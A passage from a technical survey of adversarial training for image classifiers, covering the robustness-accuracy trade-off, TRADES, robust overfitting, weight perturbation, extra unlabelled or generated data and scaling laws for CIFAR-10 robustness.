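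Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training improves ordinary accuracy when training images are scarce, especially on MNIST, as one would expect from a strong form of data augmentation. As they added more images, however, the adversarially trained networks fell behind the ordinary ones. With all of CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 92.20% with ordinary training, 89.64% with a training budget of 2/255, 86.54% with 4/255 and 79.57% with 8/255. Making half of each batch unaltered images raised the last figure to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.93% to 37.56%.

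### A task where no classifier can have both

To find out whether the training method or the data is to blame, Tsipras's group constructed a simple task in which they could prove what any classifier can achieve. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

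With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. A single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained to maximize clean accuracy will therefore use the weak features.

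An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. Their average is then centred on $-0.03y$, so the classifier that relies on it is wrong more than 99% of the time. The same budget can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is always $+1$ or $-1$.

A classifier that combines the two kinds of feature also has this problem. After the attack, a positive example with a correct strong feature has a strong feature of $+1$ and weak features that lean negative. An unaltered negative example whose strong feature is wrong looks exactly the same, so the classifier can't label both correctly.

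Let $A$ be the classifier's error rate on unaltered examples with a correct strong feature, and $B$ its error rate on those with a wrong one. Then

$$\text{clean error} = pA + (1-p)B, \qquad\qquad \text{robust accuracy} \le (1-p)A + pB.$$

Suppose the clean error is 1%. Examples with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data, so the classifier can misclassify at most a fifth of them, even if it makes no other mistakes. It therefore correctly classifies at most a fifth of the attacked examples with a correct strong feature. These make up 95% of the attacked data, so robust accuracy is at most $0.95 \times 0.2 = 19\%$. If the classifier made its mistakes on the other examples instead, this figure would be lower.

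Any classifier with clean error $\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$, which is $19\delta$ here. The limit is 76% at 96% clean accuracy. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit rises to 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, in this task, ordinary training gives a linear classifier over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives no weight to the weak features and reaches 95% on both. The lower clean accuracy is therefore a result of adversarial training working as intended. Linear classifiers trained to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens behaved similarly. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that had little to do with the label, while adversarial training used only the most informative ones.

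The proof covers the constructed task. The group extended it to photographs by analogy, suggesting that networks get their last few points of accuracy from patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. They hedged this claim, writing that current models might still rely on such patterns even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for a benchmark.

### TRADES: choosing how much accuracy to give up

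If robustness costs accuracy, a developer will want to control how much of one to exchange for the other. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting the robust error in two:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across.

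Training can't lower these two errors directly, because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient. Each needs a smooth loss that is at least as large. With two classes, let the sign of a score $f(x)$ give the predicted class. An image adds to the boundary error if the prediction is correct and some allowed $x'$ has a score of the opposite sign, which makes the product $f(x)f(x')$ negative. The loss $\phi(a) = \log_2(1+e^{-a})$ equals 1 at zero and is larger for negative values, so

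$$\text{boundary error} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')\big)\Big].$$

If the score drops from 2 to $-0.5$, the image counts as 1 in the boundary error and as 1.89 on the right-hand side. If the score drops only to 1, the image counts as 0 in the boundary error and as 0.18 on the right-hand side.

The label $y$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side. When an image is classified correctly, the label and the prediction are the same, so moving away from one means moving away from the other. The bound also counts unstable predictions that were wrong from the start. This makes it looser, but it can be computed without knowing which predictions were right.

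For any number of classes, the method, called TRADES, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,L\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big)\Big],$$

where $f(x)$ is now the list of class probabilities, $L$ is the cross-entropy and $\beta$ is the weight on robustness. The original paper writes this weight as $1/\lambda$. Only the first term uses the label, and it sees only the unaltered image. The second uses the model's own prediction as the target, as VAT does, so Zhang and colleagues note that a developer can also compute it on unlabelled images.

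Like VAT, TRADES has to start its search slightly away from the original image, so it adds a tiny amount of random noise before taking ordinary PGD steps (ten on CIFAR-10).

Raising $\beta$ pushes the decision boundary away from the images, at the expense of clean accuracy. These are results for a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), under 20 steps of PGD:

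| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Increasing it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

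On a wide network like Mądry's, TRADES with $\beta = 1$ had 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the PGD-trained model. With $\beta = 6$, clean accuracy fell to 84.92% and robust accuracy rose to 56.61%. An attack with 1,000 steps lowered that robust accuracy only to 56.43%. The method also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions. Attackers needed perturbations 11.41% larger on average to fool TRADES than to fool the runner-up.

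Later comparisons with stronger attacks are less favorable to TRADES. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, retrained a ResNet-18 with each method and tested it with AutoAttack. In that setting, TRADES had slightly higher robust accuracy than PGD training (47.62% against 46.74%) but lower clean accuracy (79.67% against 82.92%).

### Are the classes too close together?

In the constructed task, the trade-off exists because an attacker can make one class look like the other. Yang and colleagues checked whether this is possible with real images by measuring the $L_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest one of a different class. The smallest distance in the CIFAR-10 training set was 0.212, or about 54 brightness levels. An attacker who moves two images by 8 levels each brings them at most 16 levels closer, so they are still far apart. The smallest distance in SVHN was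 0.094, or about 24 levels, after they removed three bad examples from the dataset.

They then proved that a perfect classifier exists if any two images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest image. An attacker who moves an image by less than $r$ leaves it within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be 0.106, over three times the usual budget. The classifier's scores are also locally Lipschitz, meaning they change only at a limited rate as the input moves.

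The theorem counters the premise that the classes overlap, provided that the separation holds for all possible images of each class. Yang's group acknowledges measuring it only on the images in the datasets, and argues that close pairs must be rare. But a sample can look well separated even when the underlying classes overlap. In Tsipras's task with 10,000 weak features, any two examples almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, over sixty times the attacker's budget of 0.06. A dataset of tens of thousands of such examples would easily pass the separation test, even though the trade-off is proven for that task.

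Human vision is better evidence that accuracy and robustness are compatible. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out that researchers choose budgets that keep the change invisible to people, so a person is already a robust and accurate classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore. Human vision therefore leaves open whether the last few points of benchmark accuracy can be robust too.

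The second half of Yang's paper covers another possible cause of the loss in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a PGD-trained network labelled 99.84% of its unaltered training images correctly but only 83.51% of the test images, a gap of about 16 points, compared with 6 for an ordinary network. Under attack, the PGD-trained network had about 93% accuracy on training images and 43.51% on test images. It had learned to be both accurate and robust on its training images, but this did not generalize well to new ones.

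Dropout, a standard remedy for such gaps, helped in some cases. It raised the robust accuracy of TRADES with $\beta = 6$ from 48.58% to 52.32% and barely changed clean accuracy. With PGD training, it raised clean accuracy to 85.20% but lowered robust accuracy to 43.07%.

### Too little data

Raghunathan and colleagues challenged a different step in the argument, the inference that a loss of accuracy must come from a conflict in the data. They showed that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even when a perfect, fully robust predictor exists and every training label is correct.

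Their example is a linear model that predicts a number from three inputs. Suppose the true weights are $(1, 0, 2)$ and the only training point is $(0, 0, 1)$, with target 2. Many sets of weights fit this point, and the training method picks the smallest, $(0, 0, 2)$, which differs from the true weights only in that its first weight is 0 instead of 1.

Now add a second training point, $(1, 1, 0)$, with its correct target of 1. The first two weights must now add up to 1, and the smallest solution splits this equally, giving $(0.5, 0.5, 2)$. The first weight has improved, but the second, which was exactly right, is now off by 0.5. If the second input typically varies much more than the first, with a variance of 10 rather than 1, the average squared error rises:

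$$\underbrace{1 \times 1^2 + 10 \times 0^2}_{\text{one point}} = 1 \qquad\qquad \underbrace{1 \times 0.5^2 + 10 \times 0.5^2}_{\text{two points}} = 2.75.$$

The correct extra point did harm because the data still didn't determine the weights, and the preference for small weights led to a poor choice among those that fit. The harm disappears once the training points cover all three directions, so a trade-off of this kind should shrink as data accumulate, whereas the one in Tsipras's task would remain even with infinite data.

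On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan's group found that the gap in error on unperturbed images between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they added labelled images. Tsipras's group had seen the reverse, with adversarial training going from helpful to harmful as data increased. Both patterns could be part of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a concurrent analysis of a simple model in which the gap first widens with more data and then closes if the perturbations are small, but never closes if they are large enough to change the true answer.

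They also trained the networks on 500,000 extra images, with labels guessed by an ordinary network. With TRADES, clean accuracy rose from 84.0% to 89.7% and robust accuracy from 55.4% to 63.1%. An ordinary network trained on the same extra images had 96.4% clean accuracy, so the gap in clean accuracy narrowed from 11.2 points to 6.7. Lack of data therefore explains a good part of the loss in this experiment, but the rest could still come from fragile patterns of the kind Tsipras described.

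The loss of accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. When the same researchers trained a network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, its accuracy on clean images was 95.0%, compared with 94.6% after ordinary training.

### How large the loss is now

Papers on robust models usually report accuracy on unaltered images, but not how accurate the same network would be with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for 186 models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate the robust models are on average. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

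| Dataset and budget | Models | Gap to a network of matching design | Exact matches only | Gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |

The matched comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but 94 of its 184 matches are proxies. When nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for a design, the benchmark used the accuracy of a related design. For the very large WideResNet-70-16, for example, it used the 95.34% CIFAR-10 accuracy of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. This probably makes the largest robust models look better than they should. The CIFAR-100 gap shrinks by 3.5 points when only exact matches count, but only ten models have an exact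 match.

The ordinary accuracies also come from different papers with different training methods, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models in the $L_\infty$ rows had extra training data, so the figures are only rough estimates of the loss in accuracy. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 60.25% for those published in 2020 to 77.35% for those from 2024, the most recent year covered.

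Wang and colleagues proposed one of the newer methods for narrowing the gap. They looked at images so close to the decision boundary that a perturbation a tenth of the usual maximum size is enough to fool the network. Using weaker perturbations on these images during training barely changed robustness but did affect clean accuracy. Doing the same on the other images made the network much less robust.

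Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a smaller, fixed perturbation for images near the boundary. It also makes two randomly altered copies of an image, attacks both and blends the results. A consistency term trains the network to make its prediction on the blend match its predictions on the two copies before the attack, blended in the same proportions.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PGD training reached 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. RAAT raised these to 83.69% and 47.94%. Improving both is useful, but the gains are small. An earlier consistency method had already reached 83.42% clean and 47.72% robust accuracy, and *VanillaBench* lists an ordinary ResNet-18 at 93.02% clean accuracy.

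### Robustness to one kind of change

All the robust accuracies so far were measured against attacks that use the same kind of perturbation as training. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied attackers who can choose between kinds. They included perturbations limited by the $L_1$ norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker can concentrate the whole allowed change in a few pixels.

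In Tsipras's task, robustness to $L_\infty$ changes provably rules out robustness to $L_1$ changes. An attacker with an $L_1$ budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from $+1$ to $-1$. The same budget can shift the sum of the weak features by at most 2, and that sum averages 300 when there are 10,000 of them with $\eta = 0.03$. An $L_\infty$ attacker can reverse all the weak features but not the strong one. A classifier that is robust to one attacker must therefore rely on features that the other can reverse.

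Combining the features doesn't help. If the $L_1$ attacker flips the strong feature of a positive example, the result looks exactly like a negative example whose weak features the $L_\infty$ attacker has reversed. A classifier can't label both correctly, so its error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar, slightly weaker result for $L_\infty$ changes combined with small rotations and shifts.

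To train against several kinds of attack, researchers ran each attack on every image. The "max" strategy trains on whichever adversarial example has the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all of them. Both require more computation as the number of attacks grows.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and an $L_1$ budget of 2000/255, which is enough to change about eight colour values from one extreme to the other. A network trained only on $L_\infty$ attacks had 71.0% accuracy against those attacks, but 16.4% when the attacker could choose the more damaging of the two attacks for each image. A network trained only on $L_1$ attacks had 53.1% accuracy under the same test. The max strategy reached 61.1% and the avg strategy 59.4%. A single network could have reached 66.2% if the two kinds of robustness did not interfere, so the conflict on real images is much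 milder than in the constructed task.

An attacker can also combine two kinds of perturbation, for instance by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed pixel change. A network trained with the max strategy on $L_\infty$ changes and rotations had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to pick one of the two, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine them. Combining $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

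MNIST was harder than CIFAR-10 because gradient masking returned. As Mądry's group had found, networks trained against $L_\infty$ attacks on MNIST learn to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. An $L_1$ or $L_2$ attack is allowed to push a few pixels past that threshold, but the gradient for a dark pixel is zero until the pixel crosses it. PGD therefore has no gradient to follow, and the network seems robust. Networks trained on $L_\infty$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks together learned the same thresholding, and gradient-free attacks cut the accuracy of one to about 50%. The experiment showed that multi-step training, which had seemed to cure gradient masking, can also cause it.

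Recent tests suggest that the problem persists. Talluri evaluated leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench under several norms and found a gap of 23.5 points between their average and worst-case robustness. A leaderboard that uses one norm, or an average over several, would hide that weakness. Talluri also cites MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark of 16 models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging of these, the models did worse than random guessing.

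## Overfitting, extra data and scale, from 2018

Adversarially trained networks withstand attacks far better on their training images than on new ones. Yang's group measured a gap of about 50 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues had found an equally large gap two years earlier, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Under attack, their network correctly classified nearly every training image but only 47% of test images. They suspected that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, though plenty for ordinary training, are too few for robust training.

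### Why robust learning can need more examples

To show that such a shortage can exist whatever the learning method, Schmidt's group analysed a simple task with two classes. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, scattered around one centre for the first class and around its mirror image for the second:

$$y = \pm 1 \text{ with equal probability}, \qquad x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\ \sigma^2 I).$$

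The centre $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so its entries are about 1 in size. The learner has to estimate $\theta^*$ from examples. The noise $\sigma$ may grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, which is about the most a learner can tolerate and still classify well from one example.

Suppose $d = 10{,}000$ and $\sigma = 5$, so that the noise in each number is five times the signal. The learner uses a single labelled example to set the weights of a linear classifier to $w = yx$. On new examples, the noise in the 10,000 numbers mostly cancels out. The score in favour of the correct class averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

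An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.25 lowers that score by $0.25\,\|w\|_1$, the same formula Goodfellow's group used for linear classifiers. Because $w$ comes from one noisy example, its entries average about 4.07 in absolute value instead of 1. The attack therefore lowers the score by about 10,200, and robust accuracy drops to about 47%.

Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. As long as noise still dominates, the average weight has a size of about $0.8\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Per input, the attack removes $0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ from a signal of 1, so the classifier holds up only if

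$$n > 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2.$$

Since $\sigma^2$ grows like $\sqrt{d}$, so does the number of examples this classifier needs to be robust. With 100 million input dimensions and $\sigma = 50$, one example is still enough for high clean accuracy, but robustness requires just over 100.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method can do much better. After a few training examples, the learner's best estimate of $\theta^*$ is a vector $z$ with small entries. As far as the learner can tell, new examples of the first class scatter around $z$ and those of the second around $-z$. If no entry of $z$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can subtract $z$ from every example of the first class and add it to every example of the second. Both classes then scatter around zero in the same way, and no classifier can do better than guessing. The attacker can do this until $n$ reaches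 roughly $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, so the two bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor.

The theorem does not give the number of photographs a robust classifier needs, and a small change to the task removes the problem. In a second model, every input is either $+1$ or $-1$. Rounding each input to the nearer of the two values undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust accuracy too. MNIST is close to this case, and the group found that a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed there. The same layer made no difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images including an extra set of easier ones, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

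### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, developers usually train for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images rarely gets worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this does serious harm in adversarial training. When they repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy on the test images jumped to 56.8% shortly after they first cut the learning rate (the size of each weight update) at epoch 100. It then fell to 48.6%, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

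They called this robust overfitting. It develops more slowly than catastrophic overfitting and also affects networks trained with strong multi-step attacks. The table shows robust accuracy on test images under a PGD attack.

| Dataset and budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
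| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, or using the version of the network from its best epoch. It accounted for some of the field's apparent recent progress. TRADES, at 56.61% robust accuracy, had seemed almost ten points more robust than PGD training. But PGD training reached 57.7% with the same network design and attack when Rice's group stopped it at its best point. TRADES also depended on early stopping, and its robust accuracy fell to 49.4% when they trained it to the end. A later comparison under AutoAttack likewise put the two methods within a point of each other.

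Picking the epoch with the best test accuracy is unfair because it uses the test set to choose the model. To check how much this mattered, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop. A ResNet-18 chosen this way had a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best epoch on the test set.

Other standard remedies did no better than early stopping. With penalties on large weights, a ResNet-18 finished training with a robust accuracy of 47.0% at most. Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, gave 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 50.9%. Lowering the learning rate more gradually only slowed the decline, and the best epoch was worse. Wider networks were more robust but also overfitted. Only extra unlabelled images clearly improved on early stopping, raising the best robust accuracy to 59.8%.

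Rice's group could not fully explain the effect, but theory suggests that it isn't inevitable. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove that large enough networks can fit their training data almost perfectly under attack and still be robust on new data, if the classes are well separated. They construct these networks by hand, so the proof doesn't show that training would find them.

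### Perturbing the weights as well as the images

A drawback of early stopping is that it ends training while the network still makes many mistakes on attacked training images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes a way to keep training without the decline. It first measures how quickly the adversarial loss rises when the weights change slightly. Small changes barely affected the loss up to the best epoch, but afterwards the loss became more and more sensitive to them as the gap between training and test performance grew.

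Suppose two sets of weights both have an adversarial loss of 0.3 on the training images. Moving the weights by half a percent raises the loss to 0.35 for the first set and to 1.2 for the second. Ordinary adversarial training treats the two as equally good. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) prefers the first, because it minimises the loss after the worst small move:

$$\min_w \ \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|w_l\|} \ \frac1n \sum_i \ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(w+v,\ x_i',\ y_i).$$

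Here $v$ is the change to the weights, and $v_l$ and $w_l$ are the parts of $v$ and $w$ in layer $l$. The limit is relative to the size of each layer's weights. A fixed limit would mean little, because in a network with rectified linear units, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 doesn't change any output.

Each training step works as follows:

1. Run PGD on a batch of images with the current weights.
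2. Move the weights one step in the direction that most raises the loss on those adversarial images, by at most $\gamma$ times the size of each layer.
3. Compute the weight gradient at the moved weights.
4. Move the weights back and update them with that gradient.

Each image gets its own perturbation, but all images in a batch share one change to the weights. The extra step adds about 8% to training time.

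With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AWP raised the best robust accuracy under PGD from 52.79% to 55.39%. In a run with a larger $\gamma$, robust accuracy at the last epoch was 54.73%, compared with 44.44% without AWP. AWP therefore helps mostly by preventing the decline in robust accuracy during training, as *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) also concludes. With a wide network, AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.60% to 54.04% for PGD training and from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES.

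As with VAT, choosing the worst direction matters. Random changes to the weights had almost no effect until they were over half the size of the weights, and at that size they made the network hard to train. Too large a $\gamma$ in AWP also makes training hard.

The group also offers a theoretical argument, based on a bound on the gap between training and test error. The bound depends partly on how much the loss rises, on average, under random changes to the weights. AWP lowers the worst-case rise, which is at least as large as the average. But the bound applies to a network with noise added to its weights, so it supports the method without proving that it works. The group also found that low sensitivity to weight changes isn't enough to make a network robust. The early-stopped network was the least sensitive of those they compared, but not the most robust, because it had reached only 60%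 robust accuracy on its training images.

### Images without labels

If robust training needs more data, unlabelled images are the easiest to get. VAT had already used them to improve clean accuracy, and in 2019 several groups independently found that they help even more with robustness. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) explains that this works basically because training a model to keep its predictions steady under attack, as the second term of TRADES does, requires no labels.

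In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used a method they called robust self-training. They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to label the unlabelled ones, and then ran TRADES on both sets together. An ordinary classifier gets about 95% of CIFAR-10 images right, so most of these pseudo-labels are correct.

They also proved that in Schmidt's two-class task, the additional examples don't need true labels. Suppose the pseudo-labels are right two-thirds of the time. If the learner multiplies each unlabelled example by its pseudo-label and averages the results, the correct labels contribute two-thirds of $\theta^*$ and the wrong ones subtract one-third. The average is $\tfrac13\theta^*$ plus noise that shrinks as examples accumulate. A linear classifier with weights $\tfrac13\theta^*$ makes the same decisions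 as one with weights $\theta^*$, so the learner needs more examples when some labels are wrong but can still approach the same classifier.

For CIFAR-10, they took 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web-search collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from. Most images in that collection don't belong to any CIFAR-10 class, so they trained a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of these" and kept the 50,000 best matches for each real class. Robust accuracy rose to 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. The first 100,000 images gave about half the gain. Ordinary training on the same extra data left robust accuracy at 0%, so the images improved robustness only when combined with adversarial training.

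SVHN allows a cleaner test of whether extra images need true labels, because its 531,000 extra images come with labels that the researchers could hide. Against perturbations of up to 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with the true labels.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, reached the same conclusion on CIFAR-10. With 4,000 labelled images, the best existing method had a robust accuracy of 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised it to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when those images had their true labels. Even when 48% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, the extra images added 6.3 percentage points. The researchers argue that the unlabelled images mainly teach the network to keep its predictions steady, and that a wrong label is still useful for this.

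Their results with images from the web were more mixed. Under a strong attack, 200,000 Tiny Images raised robust accuracy from 52.58% to 53.35% with a network of the same size as the TRADES baseline. A network three times as deep reached 56.30%. The smaller network had low robust accuracy even on the enlarged training set, so it was probably too small to learn from all of it. With 500,000 images, its robust accuracy was 48.99%, lower than with no extra images. Uesato's group blame irrelevant pictures. Carmon's group gained from the same number, perhaps because their filter had a class for pictures that belonged to none of the ten categories.

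### Generated images and a scaling law

The supply of suitable photographs is limited, but a generative model can produce as many images as a developer has computing power for. Gowal and colleagues (2021) were among the first to use large sets of generated images in adversarial training. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) improved on this with better diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that work from this period used up to 50 million generated images, and that the 2023 network reached 70.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. They used 300 million generated images in their own work.

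| Extra training images | Year | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 2019 | 53.08% |
| 500,000 from the web, pseudo-labelled | 2019 | 59.53% |
| Up to 50 million generated | 2023 | 70.69% |
| 300 million generated | 2024 | 73.71% |

The networks in the last two rows are also much larger than the others, so the data can't take all the credit. To separate the two effects, Bartoldson and colleagues trained over 200 networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated data. They also varied the quality of the images, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower the more closely generated images resemble real ones. They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on test images. For perfect generated images, with an FID of zero, it is

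$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. A second fit converts the loss to robust accuracy under PGD, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

With unlimited weights and images, the first two terms vanish and the loss is 0.48, which gives a robust accuracy of about 90%. Lower-quality images change the second and third constants. For the best generator in the study, with an FID of 1.65, these constants are about 7.53 and 0.56, and the maximum robust accuracy drops to about 84%.

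Under the same formula, a network with 267 million weights, trained on 100 million images from that generator, has a predicted loss of $0.06 + 0.11 + 0.56 = 0.73$ and a robust accuracy of about 71%. Doubling the number of images adds only about 1.2 percentage points, and doubling the number of weights about 0.7.

Computing power is the other obstacle. With a ten-step attack and the TRADES loss, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training the best network took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. According to the formula, matching people would take about $10^{30}$, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time, even with perfect generated images. This is a long extrapolation that assumes today's training methods and network designs, and a better method would change the formula's constants.

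The law was more immediately useful for planning, since it indicated that the 2023 network was too large for the computation used to train it. Bartoldson's group therefore trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, using more images and the same total computation. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, almost a point higher than the 2023 network. Their largest network, a WideResNet-94-16, was trained on 500 million examples, counting repeats, and reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

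### Attacks that also fool people

The predicted ceiling of 90% could come from a flaw in the formula, or from attacked images that no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson's group used three of its members and GPT-4 as judges.

 

AutoAttack had fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. The three team members and GPT-4 each labelled the altered versions of those images, and the team members then labelled the originals. The team members got about 64% of the altered versions right, about 25 points less than for the originals. If they had also got the other 7,371 images right, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

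The group classed 727 of the altered images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, the network gave the same wrong answer as most of the judges. One altered picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to them.

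The study was small, and its judges knew what the research was about. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling may also be partly luck, since the human figure depends on which images fooled this network, and attacks on a different network would alter the pictures differently. Earlier work cited by Bartoldson's group found that people are more easily fooled by adversarial examples made on robust networks than by those made on ordinary ones.

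Even so, the result undermines the benchmark's assumption that a change of 8 levels never alters the correct answer. To score 100%, a network would have to label some pictures as horses after they had stopped looking like horses. The finding also weakens the argument that Yang's group based on the distances between images. An attacker can't turn one CIFAR-10 training image into another of a different class, but only needs to produce a picture that people would label differently.

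Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the 727 invalid images from the test. Without them, their network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the human estimate is 96.46%. The network is still 17 points behind, so invalid images account for only part of its failures.

The record has risen only slightly since. *VanillaBench*'s July 2026 catalogue of RobustBench models lists a WideResNet-94-16 by Amini and colleagues at 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. The catalogue's CIFAR-10 models all date from 2024 or earlier.

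### Scale without adversarial training

Most large vision models have had no adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) examined whether more ordinary data makes such models robust anyway, testing 36 of them trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks included geometric patterns laid over the picture, added objects, blur and other corruptions, and changes of artistic style. They don't use the model's gradients and have no limit on the size of the change, so the results aren't comparable with robust accuracy at 8/255.

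The researchers measured the share of correctly classified images that each attack made a model get wrong. On average, this attack success rate fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data:

$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of images}).$$

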